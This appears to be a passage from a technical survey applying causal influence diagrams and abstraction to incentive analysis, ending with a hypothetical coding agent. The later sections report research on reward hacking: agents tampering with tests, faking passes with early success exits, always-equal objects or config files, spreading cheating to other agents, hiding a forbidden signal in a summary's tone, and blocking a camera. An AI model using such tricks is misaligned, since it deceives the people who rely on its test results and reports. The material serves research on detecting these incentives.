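$$W = \varepsilon \text{ xor } D, \quad X = W$$

No experiment on the population can distinguish these models. In both models, half of the users are in a good mood after either post, every greeting fits the user's mood, and everyone clicks. If the company forces the greeting to be cheerful, half of the users click after either post. All other interventional distributions also agree.

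Only the second model has an instrumental control incentive on the greeting. Suppose the app shows post 0 and the mood stays as it is, but the greeting is the one post 1 would have produced. In the first model this greeting is the same as before and the user clicks, while in the second it is the opposite one and the user doesn't click.

Since users always click, every policy is optimal in both models, including random ones. The verdict therefore depends on letting the alternative decision vary with the policy, as Carey and colleagues' definition does. Everitt and colleagues' wording doesn't specify whether it can. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for showing post 1 removes this dependence. Post 1 becomes the only optimal choice, and in the second model, substituting the greeting that post 0 would have produced lowers utility from 1.1 to 0.1. The two models still have the same interventional distributions.

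An exact transformation that matches only distributions can therefore lose an instrumental control incentive, even if it keeps all the variables the same. Xia and Bareinboim describe the general reason, which is that answers to causal questions at one layer do not generally determine answers at a higher layer. The three layers cover what one observes, what happens under interventions, and what would have happened otherwise. Value of information and value of control need only the second layer, but the instrumental control incentive belongs to the third.

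Response incentives have the same problem. In a simplified grade predictor, race $R$ is 0 or 1, the grade equals the high school $S$, and $\varepsilon$ is a fair coin flip. One model sets $S=\varepsilon$ and the other sets $S=\varepsilon \text{ xor } R$. The predictor observes the school and receives 1 for a correct prediction. In both models, half of each racial group attends the strong school, and no experiment on whole groups would distinguish the models. But in the second model, every applicant would have attended the other school if their race had been different. Every optimal predictor is therefore counterfactually unfair in that model, while race affects no optimal predictor in the first.

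Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition rules out such pairs because it requires the models to agree in each context (each setting of the noise). In the second model, a user whose natural mood is bad will be in a bad mood after post 0 and a good mood after post 1. The first model has no matching context, because the post never changes the mood in that model.

Agreement in each context also preserves the incentive in general, if the coarse model keeps the decision, the observations and the utility unchanged. For any context $u$ and alternative decision $d$, one can compute the utility $U_{X_d}$ in two steps:

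1. Set the decision to $d$ and record the value of $X$.
2. In the same context, set $X$ to this value, set the decision to what the policy chooses, and record the utility.

Both steps are interventions. If the coarse model matches the detailed one for every joint setting of the decision and $X$, the first step in the coarse model gives the group that contains the detailed value, and the second gives the same utility as in the detailed model. If each coarse context also has the total probability of the detailed contexts it represents, averaging over contexts gives the same expectation. Every policy also has the same expected utility in both models, so the optimal policies are the same. The coarse variable therefore has the incentive exactly when $X$ does.

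The conditions are hard to meet. The recommender model that records opinion only as left or right does not meet them when posts make people angrier without changing their side. Two opinions on the same side then have different effects on clicks, so no coarse model can match the detailed one for every setting of opinion. The incentive could therefore disappear from the coarse model.

### Small errors

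Suppose a coarse model's expected utility is off by at most $e$ for every policy, with or without the observation $X$. The highest expected utility any policy achieves is then also off by at most $e$ in each case. The value of information of $X$ is the difference between these two maxima, so it is off by at most $2e$.

The bound is tight. Suppose the best policy earns 0.54 with the observation and 0.50 without it, but a coarse model gives 0.52 in both cases. No policy's value is off by more than 0.02, but the value of information falls from 0.04 to zero. Conversely, a coarse model with this error could give a value of information of 0.04 when the true value is zero. An analyst who finds zero value of information should report it as "at most $2e$". The same holds for value of control if the bound also covers every way the system could set the variable.

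No such bound exists for instrumental control incentives. The two greeting models agree on every policy's expected utility, so $e=0$, but the effect of swapping the greeting is 0 clicks in one model and 1 in the other. To bound the error, the analyst also has to bound how far off the coarse model is on the counterfactual utility $U_{X_d}$.

In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) study similar errors in bandit problems. They treat each option as an intervention on a causal model and map a detailed bandit to a coarse one. For each action, they compare the reward distribution from taking it in the detailed model and mapping the result to the coarse model with the distribution from taking the corresponding action in the coarse model. The consistency error is the largest distance between these distributions over all actions, and is zero for an exact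 abstraction. The reward discrepancy measures how much the map changes the reward values. They prove that an action's expected reward differs from that of its coarse counterpart by at most the sum of the two errors.

They also show that even an exact abstraction can map the best action to a worse one. In one of their counterexamples, which relies on symmetry, post 1 gets a click 80% of the time and post 0 gets one 20% of the time. The abstraction swaps the names of the two posts and also swaps "click" with "no click". The coarse model is exact because post 1 becomes post 0 and its 80% of clicks become 80% of non-clicks, which matches post 0's original click rate. But the best post now corresponds to the worst one.

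A map can preserve the order of rewards and still change which action is best. Suppose action $a$ always pays 1, and action $b$ pays 2 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, so $a$ has the higher expected payment, 1 against 0.8. If the coarse model records the payments 0, 1 and 2 as 0, 1 and 10, the order is unchanged and the probabilities match, but $b$ now has the higher expected payment, 4 against 1. The arguments above avoid this by keeping the utility unchanged. Zennaro and colleagues prove that the best action remains best if the sum of the two errors is at most half the gap between it and the next best.

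The simulations copied the best action from the detailed bandit to the coarse one. Both abstractions tested were exact, but the shortfall from the best possible reward went to zero only with the one that preserved the maximum. A more realistic test used a model of online advertising based on data from Adobe and a smaller model of the kind another department might have drawn up. The smaller model simplified the campaign's purposes and products and left out the time of sending. Transferring information between the two gave better results than learning in the smaller model from scratch. An imperfect map can therefore still be useful, but an analyst who predicts a system's behaviour from the best action in a coarse model should first check the gap.

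Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, work in the other direction, from a coarse model to a detailed one that takes more resources to use. They prove that the coarse counterpart of the best detailed action is worse than the best coarse action by at most twice the sum of the two errors. As with the $2e$ bound, the factor of two arises because the value of each of the two actions can be off by that sum. Their algorithm tries the coarse actions, discards those that are worse than the best one by more than this bound, and then explores only the detailed actions that correspond to the rest.

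Dyer and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated epidemic, where the learner has to choose which region to lock down. The coarse simulator used larger communities and longer time steps. With 20 trials in the coarse model and 100 in the detailed one, averaged over 10 runs, the algorithm lost less reward than standard learning in the detailed model, provided the threshold for discarding actions was small enough. This was a favourable case, because the best region belonged to the best community, so even a strict threshold rarely excluded it. They also note that the guarantee requires knowing the errors, which may not be possible.

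An analyst can use the same bound to screen a system's decisions. The system may not choose the best coarse option, so the analyst checks whether any option whose value is within twice the total error of the best option's value would be harmful.

### Decisions over many steps

Errors from grouping states can accumulate over many decisions in a row. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues test this on standard benchmarks in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Each benchmark has a target, and the value of a state is the best achievable probability of reaching it, or of avoiding it if the target is a failure. In their running example, a taxi must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The 3×3 version has 93 states and the 100×100 version has about ten million. Many of these states are interchangeable if the only question is whether the battery will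 last.

Their method first computes the value of every state and selects some of them, such as those with high values. It then looks for causes, which they define as minimal sets of facts that guarantee a state is in this selection, such as a non-empty battery at a square with a charging station. States that satisfy the same causes form one group. A one-shot version does this once, and an iterative version repeats it for finer ranges of value.

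They compare three ways to turn the groups into a model. The first averages the behaviour of the states in a group. The second gives each transition the range of probabilities found in the group. The third adds an opponent who chooses which state of the group the system is in. They prove that the last two always give an interval that contains the true value.

The average has no such guarantee. In their counterexample, the true probability of reaching the target is 0.6. Grouping two states gives 0.5, and adding a third state to the group gives 1, because in that coarse model the system can repeat one action until it succeeds. If the system could instead take a guaranteed payoff of 0.55, the first coarse model would wrongly predict that it takes the payoff. With a guaranteed payoff of 0.9, the second would wrongly predict that it goes for the target.

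| Method of grouping | Result |
|---|---|
| One-shot | kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks |
| Iterative | gave narrow intervals on 10 of 14 benchmarks and good policies on 5 of 14 |
| Dropping whole irrelevant variables | did not shrink the model at all on 38% of the benchmarks |

The last row is the usual approach in related work, and Schmidt and colleagues find that the other two consistently outperform it. It fails whenever every variable matters in some state, even if each one is irrelevant in most states. An analyst who simplifies a diagram only by deleting nodes faces the same limit. But even the best of these methods often changes what the system would do, since only 5 of 14 policies were good. Groups built around successful states also worked better than groups built around failures, which is a drawback for an analyst mainly interested in failures.

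Averaging often produced near-optimal policies in practice, but sometimes produced arbitrarily bad ones with no warning. Intervals would give an analyst some warning. Suppose a coarse model shows that a system can earn between 0.58 and 0.62 with an observation and between 0.50 and 0.54 without it. The value of information then lies between 0.04 and 0.12, so the incentive is present despite the coarseness. If the intervals overlapped, the analyst would know that the model is too coarse to establish whether the incentive is present.

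The main practical obstacle is that the method has to solve the full model before it can simplify it, and finding the causes sometimes took more than 12 hours. Schmidt and colleagues therefore also took causes from small models, with around ten thousand states, and applied them to versions with up to a million. This reduced the large models to less than 20% of their size. The resulting policy was close to optimal on several of them, but as bad as possible on others.

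## Drawing a deployed language-model agent at several levels of detail

Most of the diagrams so far have few variables because someone designed them to make one point. A deployed system doesn't come with a list of variables. The example here is a hypothetical coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands. It reads a user's task, edits a repository (a project's files), runs the project's tests and reports to the user. During training it earned one point if the tests passed at the end and another if the user approved of the work. An analyst could draw one decision for the whole session, one for each tool call (a command to an editor, a terminal or another program), or one for each token (the word or part of a word that the model writes at each step). The judgments below come from applying the criteria by hand.

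### One decision per session

In the coarsest diagram, the agent sees the task and the original repository and makes one decision, which affects the final repository and the report. The final repository determines the test result. The report and the repository shape what the user believes about the work, and approval depends on that belief and on the user's needs. Those needs also shape the task description, but the agent doesn't observe them directly.

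| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's needs | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Task description | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Original repository | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Final repository | – | no | yes | yes |
| Report | – | no | yes | yes |
| User's belief | – | no | yes | yes |

The decision has to be a plan, because the agent reacts to test output while it works. Like the policy node of the two-step recommender, the plan comes before the output. The output therefore has no response incentive and its value of information is undefined, even though an agent that ignored test output would be of little use.

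### One decision per tool call

In the testbed of *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), each run is a multi-round conversation interleaved with tool calls and their results. Suppose a session consists of an edit, a test run, a second edit and the report, and that the agent sees the whole conversation at each call. The diagram is then soluble, so the complete criterion for value of information by van Merwijk and colleagues applies. The test output now has value of information for the second edit.

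For the other three incentives, the analyst has to give all calls but one a fixed rule and apply the single-decision criteria to each call in turn. The instrumental control verdicts are:

| Call | Final repository | User's belief |
|---|---|---|
| First edit | yes | yes |
| Test run | yes | yes |
| Second edit | yes | yes |
| Report | no | yes |

The test run changes no files, but the diagram has a path from it to the repository through the output and the second edit. This is the right result, since the point of running tests is to fix the code. If both diagrams contain the same chance nodes, a node admits this incentive in the session diagram exactly when it admits it for at least one call.

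The verdict for each call depends on the rules assigned to the other calls. Everitt and colleagues suggest using the single-decision criteria only when no other mechanism adapts to the change under study. All the calls here come from one model, so if its developers gave it better documentation before the first edit and retrained it, the later edits would change too.

### One decision per token

The model receives no new information between the tokens of one tool call, so the merging rule of van Merwijk and colleagues allows those tokens to be merged into one decision without losing any policies. *MONA* divides steps at the same point, since each step ends with a reward or with a response from the environment that the policy could take into account.

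Token-level diagrams can also hide an incentive. Suppose deleting a test file takes two particular tokens in a row, and deleting it would lower the agent's utility because the user would notice. The best policy writes neither token. Changing either one alone leaves the file in place, so neither token has an instrumental control incentive on the file, even though the token-level graph admits one. If the whole call is modeled as one decision, the agent could instead write both tokens, which would delete the file and lower utility, so the incentive is present.

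Most of an agent's tokens may be reasoning that it writes before acting, and this reasoning affects what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports 201 cases in which experimenters injected an action other than the one the model eventually took. When the model had so far given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, its top choice always switched to the injected action. When that probability was 0.95 or above, the top choice switched 62.5% of the time.

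An analyst can still treat the reasoning as part of the model call if nobody else reads it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses one action per step and counts reasoning and memories as part of the prompt. But if a monitor reads the reasoning and the monitor's judgement affects the reward, the reasoning needs its own node, because a path runs from it through the monitor to utility.

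### Source code and tests

The final repository node has an instrumental control incentive in every diagram. This is desirable because the agent's job is to change the repository. Splitting the node into source code and tests shows a separate incentive on the tests. The table compares three levels of access. The last column shows the response incentive, and the others show instrumental control incentives.

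| Access to tests | Merged repository | Source code | Tests | Response to original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read only | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hidden | yes | yes | no | no |

The column for the merged repository never changes, so an analyst who used only that node couldn't tell whether write protection had helped.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark of how often models exploit test cases, compared these three levels. Read-only access prevented changes to the tests, which worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1 because it had cheated mainly by changing them. Agents could still write code that treats the tested cases specially, since that requires only reading the tests. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on the original benchmark, as one would expect if the tests have value of information.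 These results fit the table, but the models had finished training, so the results don't show what an agent would learn from training with each level of access.

Even with a "yes" for the tests, an agent can still leave them alone. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents never modified the test file on 145 unambiguous problems, though all three sometimes cheated in other ways. As a made-up example, suppose an honest fix works 60% of the time, and the user approves if the tests pass and they notice no tampering. Honest work then has an expected utility of $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$. Weakened tests always pass, so if the user notices tampering with probability $q$, its expected utility is $1 + (1-q) = 2-q$. This is higher than for honest work only if $q < 0.8$. At $q = 0.9$ the agent leaves the tests alone, but the incentive is still present because weakening them would change its expected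 utility from 1.2 to 1.1.

Two nodes may not be enough. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, study three ways to pass without solving the task:

- The solution ends the test program with a success code before it records any failure.
- The solution returns an object that counts as equal to everything.
- The agent adds a configuration file that makes failed tests appear as passed.

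None of these changes a test file, so the "no" for read-only tests would be correct, but the agent could still fake a pass. The diagram needs one node for whether the code works and another for the reported result. The desired path runs from the source code through whether the code works to the reported result, and the other paths bypass whether the code works. Hu and colleagues separate the two by running each solution a second time, outside the usual test program. *SpecBench* (2026) subtracts the score on a second set of tests from the score on the tests the agent could see.

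The modeler also has to choose what counts as "tests". *The Verification Horizon* (2026) counts changes to fixtures, snapshots, skipped tests and expected outputs as tampering. It also lists a case in which an agent noted an instruction about leaving the tests alone, then created a separate test file for the bug it was fixing. The agent changed the tests if "tests" means the test directory, but it may not have if "tests" means the files that determine the score. The second definition is the relevant one for modeling reward.

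### Memory that lasts between sessions

Suppose the agent can leave a note at the end of one session and read it at the start of the next, which has its own task and score. Whether the first session has an instrumental control incentive on the note depends on which scores training optimised. If training optimised each session for its own score, no path leads from the note to the first session's utility. If training optimised the sum of the scores, the second session's score also counts for the first session. A path then runs from the note through the second session's work to that score, so the graph admits the incentive. Memory links the sessions, but the training objective determines the horizon, though Krueger and colleagues caution that selection among learners can lengthen it.

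Like the note, the repository and the user's trust carry over from one session to the next. A test that the agent weakened in the first session makes the second session easier even if the agent remembers nothing. An agent without memory may therefore still need a diagram that covers more than one session.

The complete criterion for value of information may also fail to apply because of how the agent's memory works. If the agent starts the second session with only a short note about what it learned in the first, the diagram is insoluble, as it is for the recommender that forgets what it observed. Saving the full transcript would make the agent's diagram soluble again. The same problem arises within a session if the software shortens a long conversation to make room.

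### A second agent

Suppose the coding agent hands its work to a second agent, which finishes or reviews it. If the second agent's rule is fixed, the analyst can draw its output as a chance node and keep the single-agent criteria. The first agent then has an instrumental control incentive on that output if it affects the first agent's reward.

An experiment in *MONA* demonstrates such an incentive. An agent summarised loan applications and had to leave out the applicant's nationality, which by design perfectly predicted the correct decision. The agent's reward depended on the decision a frozen model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model used this signal in its decisions.

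If both agents are still learning, the second one adapts to the first and needs its own decision and utility nodes. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) derives such a multi-agent influence diagram from a model of deterrence by turning the adversary's move into another agent's decision. The single-agent criteria do not cover these diagrams. Everitt and colleagues point out that extra information can lower an agent's expected utility, because an adversary who knows the agent has it may act more cautiously. Two copies of a model trained together on one shared score may count as one agent with two decisions. The experiments of Kenton and colleagues could help settle whether they do.

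Agents can also pass on bad habits through the work they hand over, without any incentive to do so. Hu and colleagues trained small coding models until they cheated, then let other models see their code, read a shared memory or carry out their plans. Cheating spread by all three routes, though some models hardly adopted it. Plans from one cheating model led every coding model tested to cheat at least occasionally, while plans from a clean model led to almost no cheating.

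Their theory of chains, in which each agent learns from the previous agent's passing solutions, gives a threshold that no incentive diagram contains. Let $k$ be the number of example solutions an agent sees, $\theta_1$ the probability that it cheats when exactly one of them does, and $u_0$ its success rate when none of them does. A small share of cheating solutions grows along the chain if

$$\frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0} > 1$$

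With five examples and $\theta_1 = 0.1$, cheating spreads among agents that solve 40% of tasks honestly (the ratio is 1.25) and dies out among those that solve 80% (0.625). The same agents can therefore spread cheating on hard tasks but not on easy ones.

Reviewers helped, although they sometimes rejected genuine solutions. Most accepted more cheating solutions when they could see that the usual tests had passed. Extra information never makes an optimal reviewer worse overall, so these reviewers were probably not optimal, unless seeing the test results also led them to reject fewer genuine solutions.

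### Where the nodes come from

An analyst can take some of these variables from the system itself. The training setup determines the decisions and utilities, because it specifies which outputs the model chooses and what earns reward. The surrounding software determines some of the arrows. In the testbed of *Coding or Cheating?*, for example, only read-only operations work in "plan mode", so a diagram of that mode has no arrow from a tool call to the repository. Logs list the calls and results in order, which gives the time steps and the observations. But logs show only what the agent did in the recorded runs, and they don't include what the user believed.

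A program's source code also contains paths that no run has taken yet. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extracts dependency graphs from programs built with five common agent frameworks. The nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies such as a required human approval. The edges show which parts belong together, what each agent can call or hand over to, and where information can flow. In the main example, a research agent can search the web and hand over to a second agent that can send email. The agents share a memory, and each email needs approval.

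Such a graph is not yet an influence diagram. An analyst could translate it as follows:

| In the dependency graph | In the influence diagram |
|---|---|
| Agent | one decision per step |
| Prompt, tool result, memory that an agent reads | observations |
| Tool | chance nodes for what the tool changes |
| Shared memory | one chance node per step |
| Approval policy | chance node between a decision and its effect |
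| (nothing) | utilities, the user, the outside world |

The dependency graph can contain cycles, since an agent calls a tool and receives its result, so the analyst also has to unroll it.

Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 programs. In a sample of 60, their tool analysed 59 and found a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per program, while two older tools found at most 4 nodes and 2 edges. Across all 5,399, the median graph had 208 nodes and 206 edges, too many to use without merging and removing some. They also searched for paths by which text from a prompt could reach the inputs of a sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages or runs commands, and reported them in 238 programs (4.4%). Two of the researchers checked 100 of these reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but led to a tool that could do little harm. They also checked 100 agents with powerful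 tools for which the search had reported no paths, and found 9 missed risks.

The tool includes every dependency that the program permits, whether or not any run uses it. This works well when searching for instrumental control incentives, because an extra arrow can only add a false "yes", while a missing one can produce a false "no". The 9 missed risks are therefore the more serious errors for that search, and Wang and colleagues trace them mainly to custom code and to tools that programs attach while running. For value of information and response incentives, an extra arrow into a decision can also produce a false "no". If the diagram wrongly shows the agent reading a file, another source of the same information can look useless. The analysis doesn't cover the internals of the tools that agents call, and it excludes finished products such as Claude Code, so it could not be applied to many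 of the coding agents that people use.

### Published diagrams and how their verdicts fared

A limited search for influence diagrams of language-model systems published in 2025 and 2026 found only four papers.

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a diagram of a coding agent that decides whether to run a script it receives. The decision directly affects two utilities, helpfulness and safety. Because there are no variables between the decision and the utilities, the diagram can't show an incentive to influence tests, users or anything else. The paper instead uses diagrams for prompting. The language model draws a diagram of its own task, which is then added to the prompt. On a benchmark of harmful code, GPT-4o's refusal rate was 47% with this method, compared with 31% with an existing safety prompt. This result is evidence about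 the prompts, but it doesn't test whether the diagrams were correct. The utilities also represent what the agent should care about, which may differ from what its training rewarded.

*UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) treats the model's whole answer as the only decision and uses the diagram to split a task with several objectives into quantities that the model estimates one by one. Friedl and colleagues use influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

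Only *MONA* checks an incentive verdict against behaviour. One of its tasks resembles the coding agent. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they cover the problem. The theorem implies that ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to choose tests that make the later code reward easy to get, and that optimising each step for its own reward removes this incentive. *MONA* trains both kinds of agent with the same rewards, using ten random seeds for each. The ordinary agents wrote correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. They earned a high measured reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The agents trained one step at a time earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

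The other tasks gave similar results. In the loan task without the frozen model, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. This greatly reduced the ordinary agent's performance and did not affect the short-sighted agent's. In a small grid world, an agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera, and only agents with a longer horizon did so. The evidence is still narrow because the language-model tasks had two steps, and the researchers told the coding model that it was a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

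Deployed models may also fail to follow an incentive that a diagram correctly identifies. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose among reports under different audit policies. When the prompt listed the expected utility of each report, they almost always picked the best one. When it only described the policy, they chose truthful reports much less often.

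### A rule for reporting verdicts

Since so few verdicts have been tested, an analyst should not rest a conclusion on one diagram. A better procedure is:

1. Draw every diagram that a knowledgeable critic could defend. For the coding agent, this means at least one per session and one per tool call, with the repository split, and one for each plausible horizon. A diagram that merges something the agent sees with something it doesn't see is not defensible.
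2. Tabulate the verdicts, and mark those that are undefined or whose variable is missing. A missing variable does not count as a "no".
3. Rely on a verdict if it is the same in every diagram that can express it.
4. For the rest, state which fact or experiment would decide the question.

The table applies this to the coding agent with write access to the tests. The first four rows cover instrumental control incentives. The last two diagrams each have one decision per session, and their verdicts apply to the first session.

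| Variable | One session | Per tool call | Two sessions, separate scores | Two sessions, summed scores | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | yes | yes | yes | yes | rely on it |
| Tests | yes | yes | yes | yes | rely on it |
| User's belief | yes | yes | yes | yes | rely on it |
| Note in memory | not drawn | not drawn | no | yes | check which scores training counted |
| Test output (value of information) | undefined | yes | undefined | undefined | yes, for single calls |

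A "yes" in every column still means only that the structure allows the incentive. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether usefulness drives an agent's behaviour by comparing two versions of a task. The agent may perform the same act in both, but the act helps with the task in only one. For the coding agent, both versions could permit changes to the tests, but one would score the work on the changed tests and the other on the originals. If the agent changes the tests more often when the changed tests are used for scoring, the difference is due to the reward. A finished model can show this difference only if it is able to tell the versions apart. To test what the reward teaches, the developers would have to train a separate copy under each version.
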